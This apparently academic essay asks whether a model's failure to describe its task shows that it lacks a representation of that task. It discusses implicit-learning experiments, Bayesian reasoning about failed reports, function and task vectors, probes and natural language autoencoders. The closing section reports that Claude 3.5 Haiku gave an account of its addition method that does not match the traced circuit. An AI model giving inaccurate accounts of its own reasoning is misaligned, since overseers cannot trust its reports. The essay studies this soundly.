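A person who sorts strings by familiar pairs has an internal state that carries information about the strings and causes the sorting, and it works to some extent on new strings. This state doesn't represent the grammar, so asking about the grammar won't reveal it. Shanks and St. John inferred this from the pattern of errors and from what people could do when asked about pairs, not from people's failure to describe the rules.

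### Objections and later experiments

Defenders of implicit learning object that the more sensitive tests may not measure awareness, because someone who picks the right continuation of a string, or finds a pair familiar, may be drawing on unconscious knowledge. Shanks and St. John admit that they have to assume otherwise, and that the assumption may be wrong. They reply that if only free verbal reports count, nobody will ever be able to tell a lack of awareness from an insensitive test. I don't think either side wins, because they disagree about what "conscious" should mean. Whether a representation exists doesn't depend on that definition, and both sides agree that people who pass such a test have learned something.

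Some evidence suggests that people also learn more than fragments. In one experiment, people studied strings of letters and then judged whether sequences of musical tones followed the same grammar. They did only about 5 percentage points better than chance, but remembering letter pairs could not have helped them judge tones. Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012), in *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, used grammars with clauses nested inside other clauses, as in "the Labrador which chased the poodle that was hiding barked", where "barked" belongs to a noun many words earlier. They report that people unconsciously learned relations between classes of words, even over long distances, and not just which words occur next to each other. If they are right, learning only fragments can't fully explain why people fail to state the rules.

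*Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011) argues more broadly that people can know things they can't report. Most native speakers speak fluently and are very good at spotting mistakes, but they can't say what rules they follow. In experiments where people learn to control a simulated system, practice improves their control without a similar improvement in what they can say about it. Shanks and St. John offer an explanation for these experiments. People may simply learn what to do in each situation, while the questionnaire asks how the system works. Language is harder for them to explain, since memorised fragments seem a poor account of how people understand sentences they have never heard.

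Newer experiments have not settled the matter. Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, tried to measure grammar learning by reaction times alone. The first nonsense word in a sequence such as "bek kiv jat" always predicted the last, so people who had learned this should have clicked on the last word sooner. In three experiments they found little evidence of this speed-up, although similar earlier studies had reported positive results. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* cites earlier work to support the view that people can get better at a sequence without being aware of it, but its own experiments did not directly measure what people explicitly knew.

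In *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015) reviewed 73 studies of a task in which people search for a letter T among L-shaped distractors. Half of the displays repeat, and people get faster on those. Afterwards, the experimenters test whether people can recognise the repeated displays or guess where the T would be. Of 181 such tests, 78.5 percent found no statistically significant awareness, and researchers had treated such results as evidence that the learning was unconscious.

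But if nobody had been aware, only about 5 percent of the tests should have been significant by chance, and 21.5 percent were. When Vadillo and colleagues pooled the 96 results that gave enough detail, people scored clearly above chance, by 0.31 standard deviations on average. They still scored 0.16 above chance when the analysis excluded every result that was significant on its own. Tests with more trials were more likely to detect awareness, and in one experiment a measure detected it with 96 trials but not with 24. Many of the null results were therefore probably false negatives. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the learning was conscious, which I think is a little strong. An above-chance average shows that some people recognised some displays, but it doesn't show that this recognition explains all of the learning.

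A test can also be too noisy to tell people apart. *Kelley’s Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* reports the reliability of awareness measures in 18 experiments, which is roughly how well the two halves of a measure agree with each other. Reliability exceeded 0.7 in only four of the experiments, and in half of them it was negative or close to zero. Such low reliability undermines the common practice of separately studying the people who scored as unaware. *Regressive research* describes data in which people's awareness scores on two tests correlated at only 0.37. With a test like that, many of the people who score low are merely unlucky and would score higher if tested again.

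### How much a failure is worth

Philosophers of science discuss a general version of this problem under the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan to a dispute among geologists in the 1890s. One of them, Dugald Bell, argued that the sea had never covered a certain stretch of land, because it would have left traces in "innumerable localities" and there were hardly any. His argument was strong, but similar reasoning gave only a weak argument that the coelacanth, a fish missing from the fossil record since the Cretaceous, was extinct, and in 1938 someone caught a live one. Elliott Sober showed in 2009 that a missing trace is strong evidence of absence only if one would very likely have found the trace had the thing existed. If finding it was unlikely anyway, its absence is still evidence,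 so the slogan is strictly speaking false, but the evidence is so weak that ignoring it does little harm.

The same reasoning gives a number for a failed report. Let *s* be the chance that a system reports correctly if it has the representation in question, and *g* the chance that it reports correctly if it doesn't. The letter *g* covers lucky guesses, common-sense theories and anything else that produces the right words without the representation. A system with the representation fails with probability 1 − *s*, and a system without it fails with probability 1 − *g*. By Bayes' theorem, a failure multiplies the odds in favour of absence by

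(1 − *g*) / (1 − *s*).

If *s* is greater than *g*, the ratio is above 1 and a failure is some evidence of absence. If they are equal, a failure is not evidence either way.

How strongly a failed report suggests that a representation is absent depends on *s*, the chance that a system with the representation answers correctly, and *g*, the chance that a system without it guesses correctly. In a hypothetical group of 200 systems that all do a task well, 100 have the representation and 100 lack it. If the question is hard to answer and impossible to guess, *s* might be 0.07 and *g* would be 0. Then 93 systems with the representation fail, as do all 100 without it. About 52 percent of the failures come from systems that lack the representation, compared with 50 percent of the whole group, so a failure is almost no evidence of absence. If the question is easy for systems with the representation,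 *s* might be 0.9 and *g* 0.1. Then 10 systems with the representation and 90 without it fail, so a failure makes absence 90 percent likely.

In the first case a *correct* report would have been decisive, because only a system with the representation can give one. A test that can confirm a representation may therefore be useless for showing that there isn't one. Multiple-choice questions tend to be better at ruling out a representation than at confirming one. With two options *g* is 0.5, and if *s* is 0.9, a wrong answer multiplies the odds of absence by 5, while a right answer multiplies the odds of presence by only 1.8. The wrong answer is informative only because *s* is high. *Is Statistical Learning of a Salient Distractor's Color Implicit* describes researchers asking a single forced-choice question at the end of an experiment, and repeats the criticism that this is too insensitive to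 detect partial awareness. If partial knowledge raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.6, a wrong answer multiplies the odds of absence by just 1.25.

If *s* is lower than *g*, a failure favours *presence*. Something like this may have happened with the model that got worse at listing its forbidden ingredients as it learned to leave them out. For that question, a poor list would be weak evidence that the training had worked.

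These cases started from even odds, but a tester usually knows more. If a model handles unfamiliar versions of a task well, the tester might already be 95 percent confident that it represents the task. Failure on the hard question from the first case would then raise the probability of absence from 5 percent to about 5.4 percent. Failure on the good question from the second case would raise it to only about 32 percent, so the tester should still think the representation is probably there.

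The information criterion matters here too, because *s* depends on which representation the question is about. Suppose 300 people can all sort strings to some extent. A hundred have learned the full grammar, a hundred have learned fragments, and a hundred have learned neither and rely on some crude bias. When the experimenter asks for the grammar, 80 of the first group can give it and nobody else can. Of the 220 who fail, 20 know the grammar and 100 know fragments. Failing therefore lowers the chance that a person knows the grammar from 33 to 9 percent, but lowers the chance that they know *either* the grammar or fragments only from 67 to 55 percent. So the same failure can be good evidence that a person hasn't learned the grammar but poor evidence that they have no representation driving the sorting.

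### Why the chance of a correct report is often low

Even when a model has a representation of its task, its report passes only if the four later steps, from the content of that representation to the grader's verdict, all succeed. The value of *s* is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If every step works 95 percent of the time, *s* is about 0.81, and with even odds beforehand and no lucky guesses, a failure makes absence 84 percent likely. At 80 percent per step, *s* falls to 0.41 and the probability of absence to 63 percent. At 60 percent per step, *s* is 0.13 and the probability of absence is 53 percent, barely above the initial 50 percent. A single unreliable step is enough to make *s* low, because *s* can't be higher than that step's chance of success.

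Asking many times makes up for a low *s* only to the extent that the failures are independent, and failures under similar prompts rarely are. In the first invented case, each failure multiplies the odds of absence by about 1.075, so 20 independent failures would multiply them by more than 4, and 200 by about two million. But an *s* of 0.07 could mean two different things. Every system with the representation could have a 7 percent chance of success on each try, or 7 percent of such systems could always answer while the other 93 percent never can, because something between the representation and the words is missing. In the second situation, 200 failures would multiply the odds by the same 1.075 as one failure.

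Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If half of the systems with the representation can never report it under this kind of prompt, then repeated failures can at most double the odds that the representation is absent, and a tester who starts out 50 percent confident of absence can't get beyond 67 percent. The remedy is a different kind of test, which may avoid the obstacle. Bell's argument about the sea was strong because the sea leaves many kinds of traces, so where some are missing, others should turn up. With people, following a failed interview with recognition, prediction and completion tests achieves much more than rewording the same question twenty times.

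### Measuring the two chances

Whether a failed report counts as evidence depends on *s* and *g*, so it is odd that experimenters seldom measure them. They can estimate *g* by putting the question to someone who can't have the representation. Nisbett and Wilson asked students about a description the students hadn't read, and found that their answers matched those of students who had read it. A model's developers can ask the model the same question before training it on the task.

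To estimate *s*, the tester needs a task for which the representation certainly exists, and must ask about it in the same way. Alamia and colleagues were close to having one. At the end of their experiment, people studied the diagram of the grammar and then sorted strings from memory, for most grammars about as well as with the diagram in front of them. If the researchers had repeated their questions about the rules at that point, they would have learned how often people who know a grammar can report its rules. If most people had failed, the earlier failures would have been very weak evidence that people had no representation of the grammar.

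A 1932 study of ordinary concepts gives a rough estimate of *s*. Ericsson and Simon report that Smoke asked people who had learned to pick out examples of a concept to define it, and 20 to 25 percent of the definitions were defective, usually because they were too broad. If all of these people had the concept, *s* was between 0.75 and 0.8. But some of them may have sorted by remembering examples, and so had no definition to give. The estimate therefore depends on how good the evidence is that they had the concept.

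How researchers score the answers also matters. In a study by Mathews and colleagues, people learning an artificial grammar paused occasionally to give instructions to an imaginary partner. A second group then sorted strings by following those instructions. The second group did worse than the original learners, so the instructions had left something out. This method gives credit for fragmentary answers that a grader comparing them with the official rule would reject.

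Small samples can also mislead. If a tester tries 20 tasks with a known representation and gets no correct reports, *s* could still be as high as 14 percent. A single failure would be almost no evidence whether *s* is 0 or 14 percent, but the difference matters a good deal to a tester who wants to combine many failures.

The hardest problem is whether *s* carries over from one task to another. Geologists face a similar problem when they ask why certain rocks that form where tectonic plates collide are missing from a long stretch of the Earth's past. Robert Stern, whose work Brewer discusses, argues that if plates had been moving during that stretch, the evidence would have survived, because it survived from both before and after. The objection is that something peculiar to that period may have destroyed it. The same objection applies when a tester teaches a person or a model a rule in words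 and finds that they can repeat it. A rule learned from examples may take a form that is much harder to put into words, in which case an *s* estimated from rules taught in words would be too high for rules learned from examples.

Brewer thinks that geologists are right to treat such gaps as evidence even where the probabilities are poor, because this prompts them to investigate what might have destroyed the rocks. That is a good reason to look further, but not to believe that the plates stood still. For a model that fails to describe its task, looking further means finding tasks that it learned from examples and certainly represents, then measuring how reliably it reports them. The tester can't use those reports to establish that the model represents the tasks, since their reliability is being measured.

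## Finding a task representation without asking the model

Researchers can look for a task representation by reading and changing a model's activations. In 2023, two groups independently found ways to do this for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. For example, given "hot → cold, up → down, big →", a model continues with "small", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Whatever the model has learned from the examples is in its activations, so researchers can try to isolate it and insert it while the model processes another prompt.

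### Function vectors, with antonyms as the example

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began with a crude test on GPT-J. They averaged the model's activations at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word without any examples. The model gave the right antonym 24.3 percent of the time.

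An average of whole activations mixes the task with everything else the prompts have in common, so they next looked for the parts of the model that carry the task. They concentrated on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-J has 16 of them in each of its 28 layers. If h(ℓ) is the vector at the last token after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + m(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j),

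where a(ℓ, j) is what head j adds and m(ℓ) is what the rest of the layer adds. Each head's contribution is a separate term, so researchers can record it or replace it. For antonyms, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct antonym pairs, and average each head's output at the last token. Call this average ā(ℓ, j).
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "night". The model now gets far fewer antonyms right.
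3. Run the shuffled prompts again, but replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's causal effect is P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it).
4. Average this effect over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept ten.
5. Add up those heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. The sum, v = Σ ā(ℓ, j), is the function vector for antonyms.
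6. Give the model a new word with no examples, and add v to the activation at the last token, so that h(ℓ) becomes h(ℓ) + v.

The same ten heads serve for every task, and only their outputs differ. Across six tasks, adding the matching function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and that of Llama 2 70B, a larger model, from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. The researchers counted only words that the model got right with ten examples in its prompt, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to continue 'The word "x" means', it gave the antonym of x 1.5 percent of the time without the vector and 55.2 percent of the time with it.

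The antonym vector is the same whether the word is "big" or "hot", so it can't contain the answer. Later layers have to combine it with the word, which would explain why adding it in late layers has little effect. Todd and colleagues therefore describe the vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing it. They compare it to a function reference, which a program uses to call a procedure written elsewhere.

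Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took a more direct route. They proposed that a model's processing of some examples S and a query x splits into two stages:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)).

Here T is the whole model, A compresses the examples into one vector, and f applies that vector to the query. To separate A from f, the researchers first ran the examples with a dummy query, "Plum", so that the vector could not contain information about the real query. They then ran the real query without examples and, at a middle layer, replaced the activation at the final arrow with the one from the first run. A task vector is therefore a whole activation that replaces another, whereas a function vector is a sum of selected heads' outputs that researchers add to the existing activation.

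On 18 tasks, models given a task vector instead of examples kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither, accuracy was only 10 to 20 percent. Hendel and colleagues also tested a vector that conflicted with the prompt. When the examples showed picking the last item of a list but the vector came from prompts about picking the first, the model picked the first item 78 percent of the time. These vectors meet both parts of the definition of an internal task representation, because they encode which task to do and cause the model to do it.

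Both groups also tried to read their vectors as words, by passing them through the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into a probability for each token. Todd and colleagues' plural vector gave plural nouns such as "cards" and "helmets", and their antonym vector gave words like "negate" and "counterpart", but their English-to-French vector gave nonsense. Hendel and colleagues found "alphabet" and "preceding" in a vector for naming the previous letter, although neither word had appeared in the prompt. Such words hint at the task, but they don't explain why the vector works. When Todd and colleagues built a new antonym vector with the same 100 top words, its accuracy was 4.8 percent, against 48.2 percent for the original.

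### Where the vectors stop working

A task vector may be much less than a general rule. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that it works like a single worked example, blended from the examples in the prompt. They show that in a simplified model, one example allows only a "rank-one" calculation, which turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector u. It can't handle most tasks that run in both directions, like turning small letters into capitals and capitals into small letters. If the calculation W turns x into y and y back into x, both are multiples of u, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1, which means W can only copy x or reverse its sign.

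The proof covers only the simplified model, but Llama-7B behaved as the proof predicts. With ten examples in the prompt, it always switched the case of a letter correctly. With a task vector instead, it was right 55 percent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed the case. It usually gave the right letter, but often in the wrong case. Separate task vectors for switching to uppercase and to lowercase each worked at least 91 percent of the time. Antonyms also run in both directions, but there a single vector did nearly as well as the examples, with 73 percent accuracy against 83 percent. Dong and colleagues expected this exception because they treat turning a word into its opposite as reversing a sign.

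The vectors also depend on how the prompt poses the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, from open-ended prompts in English and in another language, and from multiple-choice questions. In four models, the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation pointed in nearly orthogonal directions. When the researchers added antonym vectors to a prompt ending in "salty", the vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts raised the probability of fragments of French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

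Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. They found such heads in layers similar to those of the heads with the strongest causal effects, but the top ten of each kind never had more than one head in common. Vectors built from the more consistent heads favoured "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. But they generally had weaker effects than function vectors, and they did very little on prompts without examples. Searching for consistency therefore picks out mostly different heads from searching for causal effects, and neither search finds a single state that both represents the relation consistently and strongly affects the answer.

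Sometimes extraction finds very little even though the model can do the task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested vectors on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". With the vectors, GPT-J found the negating word, "not", with about 90 percent accuracy, and Qwen3-4B with about 80 percent. Accuracy was only between 0 and 50 percent for finding the words that the negation applies to. The test included only sentences that the models had got right when given ten examples, so the models had some way of doing the task that the vectors failed to capture. Failing to find a vector can therefore be as weak a sign that a model has no representation of a task as the model's failure to describe it.

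### Vectors that steer a model to answers nobody can read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether, when a vector makes a model give the right answer, that answer can also be found somewhere in the model's layers. It used 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals and first letters, and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight templates, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =". Taking a vector from one template and testing it on another gives 56 directed pairs per task in each model, or 4,032 pairs in total.

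Nadaf's vectors were simpler than those of Todd and colleagues. Each was the model's average activation on 15 prompts with worked examples, minus its average on 15 prompts without them. Nadaf multiplied the vector by a number α before adding it, and reported the accuracy at the best α and the best layer. The vectors usually worked well on new templates. On the base Llama model, the plural vectors worked 84.5 percent of the time on their own template and 88.7 percent on others.

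Nadaf used the logit lens to see what the layers contained. It passes an intermediate activation straight to the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. The lens succeeded on an item if the correct answer's token was among the ten most probable. This criterion tested for an answer such as "Paris", not for the words "capital city" or a description of how to find a capital. The main readings also came from prompts without examples or the added vector.

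A task on a given model counted as steerable if adding the vector gave more than 10 percent accuracy, and as readable if the lens succeeded on more than 10 percent of items at its best layer. Nadaf expected to find tasks where the answer was readable but steering failed. The 72 combinations of task and model came out the other way:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
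| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Some of the ten gaps were very large. On the base Llama model, adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 gave 88 percent accuracy, while the lens reached at most 5.6 percent at any layer.

The vectors themselves were no more readable. When Nadaf turned them into words, even those that steered a model with over 90 percent accuracy gave fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode "computational instructions" and not answers. They don't encode answers, since one vector serves every country, but the unreadable fragments are weak evidence that they encode instructions, because a blended example might look just as strange.

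Nadaf's prompts also name the task already, as in "The capital of France is". Some of the improvement may therefore come from getting the model to answer in the expected form rather than from telling it which task to do. This is less of a problem for Todd and colleagues' experiments that used a bare word as the prompt.

A bigger problem is that the steered answers and the lens readings were scored differently. A steered answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, usually five, whereas the lens had to produce the right token immediately. On the base Llama model, the lens produced the right capital at most 7.8 percent of the time, even after Nadaf had added the vector. At the last layer, the lens does almost exactly what the model does to choose its next token, so it should produce the capital if the model is about to write it. The model probably often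 wrote something else first, or began the capital with a different token from the one counted as correct for the lens. Some of the ten gaps may therefore come from the scoring rather than from answers hidden in the network.

Adding the vector also closed at least one gap in what the lens could recover. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the lens recovered an object's colour 1.2 percent of the time without the vector and 91.8 percent of the time with it. The model may not have been computing the colour without the vector.

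### Why readable information may be unused

The lens can also miss information that a layer stores in a different form from the last layer. Nadaf therefore tried a "tuned lens", which rescales and shifts each number in an activation to make it more like the last layer's. It closed only one of the gaps, which Nadaf counted as 14 for this check instead of ten. A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in five of the original ten cases. For first letters on the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the probe found the right letter 91.2 percent of the time at one layer, compared with 8.1 percent at best for the lens.

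But a powerful probe can score well without reading anything useful from the activations, by learning which answers are common or memorising its training data. Nadaf guarded against this with a control task, a method that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains a second, identical probe on the same activations but with the answers shuffled, so its score can come only from such shortcuts. In the first-letter case the control probe scored 34.6 percent, so most of the main probe's 91.2 percent probably came from useful information in the activations.

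The colours of objects show why the control matters. The probe put the right colour among its top ten guesses 82 to 88 percent of the time on all six models, but the control scored 88 to 99 percent, because there are so few common colours that ten guesses cover almost all of them.

This also weakens Nadaf's claim that five cases remained "invisible to every decoder". Three of the five are about colours, where the control was so close to 100 percent that the main probe had almost no room to do better. The test could therefore hardly have detected information about the colour even if it was there. The other two cases, first letters on base Llama and synonyms on instruction-tuned Mistral, are better evidence, although a stronger probe might still succeed.

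Even when a probe beats its control, the model may not use the information the probe reads. When a model produces the opposite of "hot", its activations may still contain information about the word's first letter. A probe could learn to read that letter even though the model's later layers don't use it to produce "cold".

Interventions can test whether a model uses a representation, but they also need controls, because a large enough change to its activations in almost any direction may change its answer. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) gives a careful example with Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to name the next or previous item among 16 integers or among the letters a to p. For each integer, Shan subtracted the activation when the model had to name the next number from the activation when it had to name the previous one. Adding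 this difference while the model was finding the letter after "i" should make it less likely to answer "j" and more likely to answer "h".

Shan compared the effect with the effects of a difference taken from the wrong operation, 32 random vectors of the same length, and four procedures that should have changed nothing. The study covered 36 combinations of wording, material and operation, and only one passed in both separate rounds. That result is fairly convincing, because neither the random vectors nor the wrong operation worked as well. The other 35 don't all count as negative findings. In each round, at least two thirds of the combinations never reached the causal test, mostly because the model wasn't accurate enough at the basic tasks.

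### Translating activations into sentences

The lens and most probes return single words or labels. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a tool that returns whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

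L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation between activations.

Nothing in this formula requires the text to be readable, or even related to the meaning of the activation. The text stays in English because both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, and because a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting from that style.

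The texts can still be useful. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the text suggested that it was planning to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the text to fit "mouse", turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. In about half of the attempts, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead.

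Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text *identifies* the activation. Suppose a text says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If someone replaced the explanation with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would drop only to the extent that the new words pointed to a different activation, not because the claim was false.

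An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested what an internal representation does, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model seemed to form a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers suppressed that representation and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model hadn't been using the representation to find the capital, it would probably have answered something else.

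Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the reconstructor is sensitive to truth. Removing a true claim from the text generally hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim close to the topic also hurt more than removing an unrelated one, as we would expect if the reconstructor responds to topic rather than truth. All these claims were also about the passage the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it. Invented claims did not become rarer during training, either.

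*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for a similar tool by Chalnev. The tool's texts were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. A text can therefore identify an activation while leaving out some of the information in it.

The rabbit experiment is harder for Šekrst and Geld to dismiss, because changing the text changed the poem as predicted. They reply that the word "rabbit" had identified a relevant state, but that researchers needed steering to find out what the state does. This seems right, but it is only an objection to relying on the texts alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves recommend reading the texts for recurring themes and checking the resulting ideas by other means.

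Later tests support the same conclusion. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B did better when it read the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when it read the original documents, so the descriptions bring out information that the model fails to report. Training improved results on every test at first, but some later got worse while the reconstructions kept improving, so the reconstruction score isn't a reliable guide to how informative the descriptions are.

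One of the tests on which results got worse comes close to checking for the steps of a task. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen answer maths problems without writing any working, and checked whether the verbalizer's text mentioned a technique such as Vieta's formula. A text passed if the technique was plausible for that problem and answer, whether or not Qwen had used it. The verbalizer is a language model and may well have learned how people usually solve such problems, so it could confabulate a sensible method from that general knowledge instead of getting it from the activation.

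### Selecting a task without spelling out its steps

Function and task vectors, which can be found without asking the model anything, are good evidence that models represent tasks internally, at least for simple tasks with short answers. They may also satisfy Davies's requirement of a common cause, since the same few attention heads help produce many different antonyms.

But task vectors are not good evidence that the model stores a description of the task. If Dong and colleagues are right, a task vector does roughly what the example "hot → cold" does. An English speaker can tell from that example that the task is to give opposites, but it doesn't show how to find the opposite of a word. The speaker has to know that already, and so does the model. The vector's failure to cover both directions between capital and small letters is consistent with this, since a written instruction to switch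 the case of each letter would have covered both.

The best evidence for something more like an instruction comes from adding and subtracting vectors. Todd and colleagues took GPT-J's vector for copying the last word of a list, added the vector for giving the capital of the first country, and subtracted the vector for copying the first word. With the resulting vector, the model gave the capital of the *last* country 60 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent using a vector extracted directly from examples of that task and 32 percent using ten examples in the prompt. The vectors therefore seem to have separable parts, one for which word to use and one for what to do with it. The same arithmetic worked badly for other tasks, including antonyms, where accuracy was 7 percent, compared with 25 percent using ten examples in the prompt.

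Even where the arithmetic works, the parts identify the word and the relation, but not how the model gets from France to Paris. To show that a vector describes the steps, researchers would have to change one part of it and correctly predict which step of the model's calculation would change, much as editing the stored line of text changed the third sorting machine's rule. None of these experiments did that. They also don't rule out a description of the steps elsewhere in the network, because a vector can select a procedure however the network stores it. But a model could find antonyms using only a vector that selects the task and layers that carry it out. If someone then asked the model how it finds them, its representation of the task would contain enough information for it to answer "I give the opposite", but not to describe its method.

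## Arithmetic: a model that describes one method and uses another

Addition is one of the few tasks where researchers have both traced how a model gets its answer and asked the model how it did so. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95, then described a method that doesn't match the one the researchers traced.

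### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the model. This network has 30 million artificial neurons, called "features", and only a few hundred are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "this number ends in 9". For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influence each other and the answer. To interpret the addition features, they checked which of the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 made each one active.

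Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the graph for 36 + 59 in most detail. It has parallel paths that do different jobs:

- *Approximate size.* Features for numbers of about the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path estimates the size somewhat more precisely.
- *Last digit.* Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding those two endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

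The paths combine late in the network to produce 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. This works whenever the estimate is within four of the true sum, because the nine numbers that close to the estimate all end in different digits. The model doesn't need a separate step to carry a 1 to the tens column.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the network needs such entries because a feature becomes active when the contributions of its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Suppose one feature detected sums of 5 directly, responding to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions of all four numbers together would exceed twice the threshold, so at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would also exceed the threshold, and the feature would respond to a wrong sum. The network therefore needs the table entries as an intermediate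 step.

The model also uses this table entry outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. One component thus contributes to many answers that share a pattern, as Davies requires of tacit knowledge.

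Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activity of chosen features in the model itself. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give a last digit of 2, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Reversing the size features suppressed the size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

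The answers 98 and 91 don't rule out the schoolbook method, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also carry a 1. Better evidence comes from reversing the feature for adding 6 and 9, which spread the model's answers over a range of about five. Someone using the schoolbook method who lost the result of the ones column wouldn't know the last digit, so their answers should spread over at least ten numbers. The narrower range suggests the model was estimating the whole sum separately.

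*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* similarly reports that some layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while others mainly compute properties such as whether it is even or odd.

The graph still leaves a lot out, and a carrying step could be in the missing part. The imitation network had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the part it failed to reconstruct appears in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain why the model draws information from some earlier tokens and not others. Removing the less important features to make a graph readable typically loses another 20 percent of the behaviour it explains. None of these figures measures how much of the 36 + 59 calculation remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues say only that their successful cases capture a small fraction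 of the model's mechanisms, and that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The model's own account

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it had got that, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens", giving the last step as 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. They also traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as for the bare sum, so the chat setting hadn't made the model switch to the schoolbook method.

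The account is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. But the account also describes carrying a 1 and adding the tens column separately, while the graph shows an estimate of the whole sum instead. Lindsey and colleagues reported only this one exchange, so it doesn't show how often the model would give a false account.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests an explanation. The model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance. If so, it would probably say it carried the 1 whatever method it used, and its saying so would be no evidence either way about whether it did. Even if a model did carry the 1, its correct description would not show self-knowledge until someone had ruled out confabulation.

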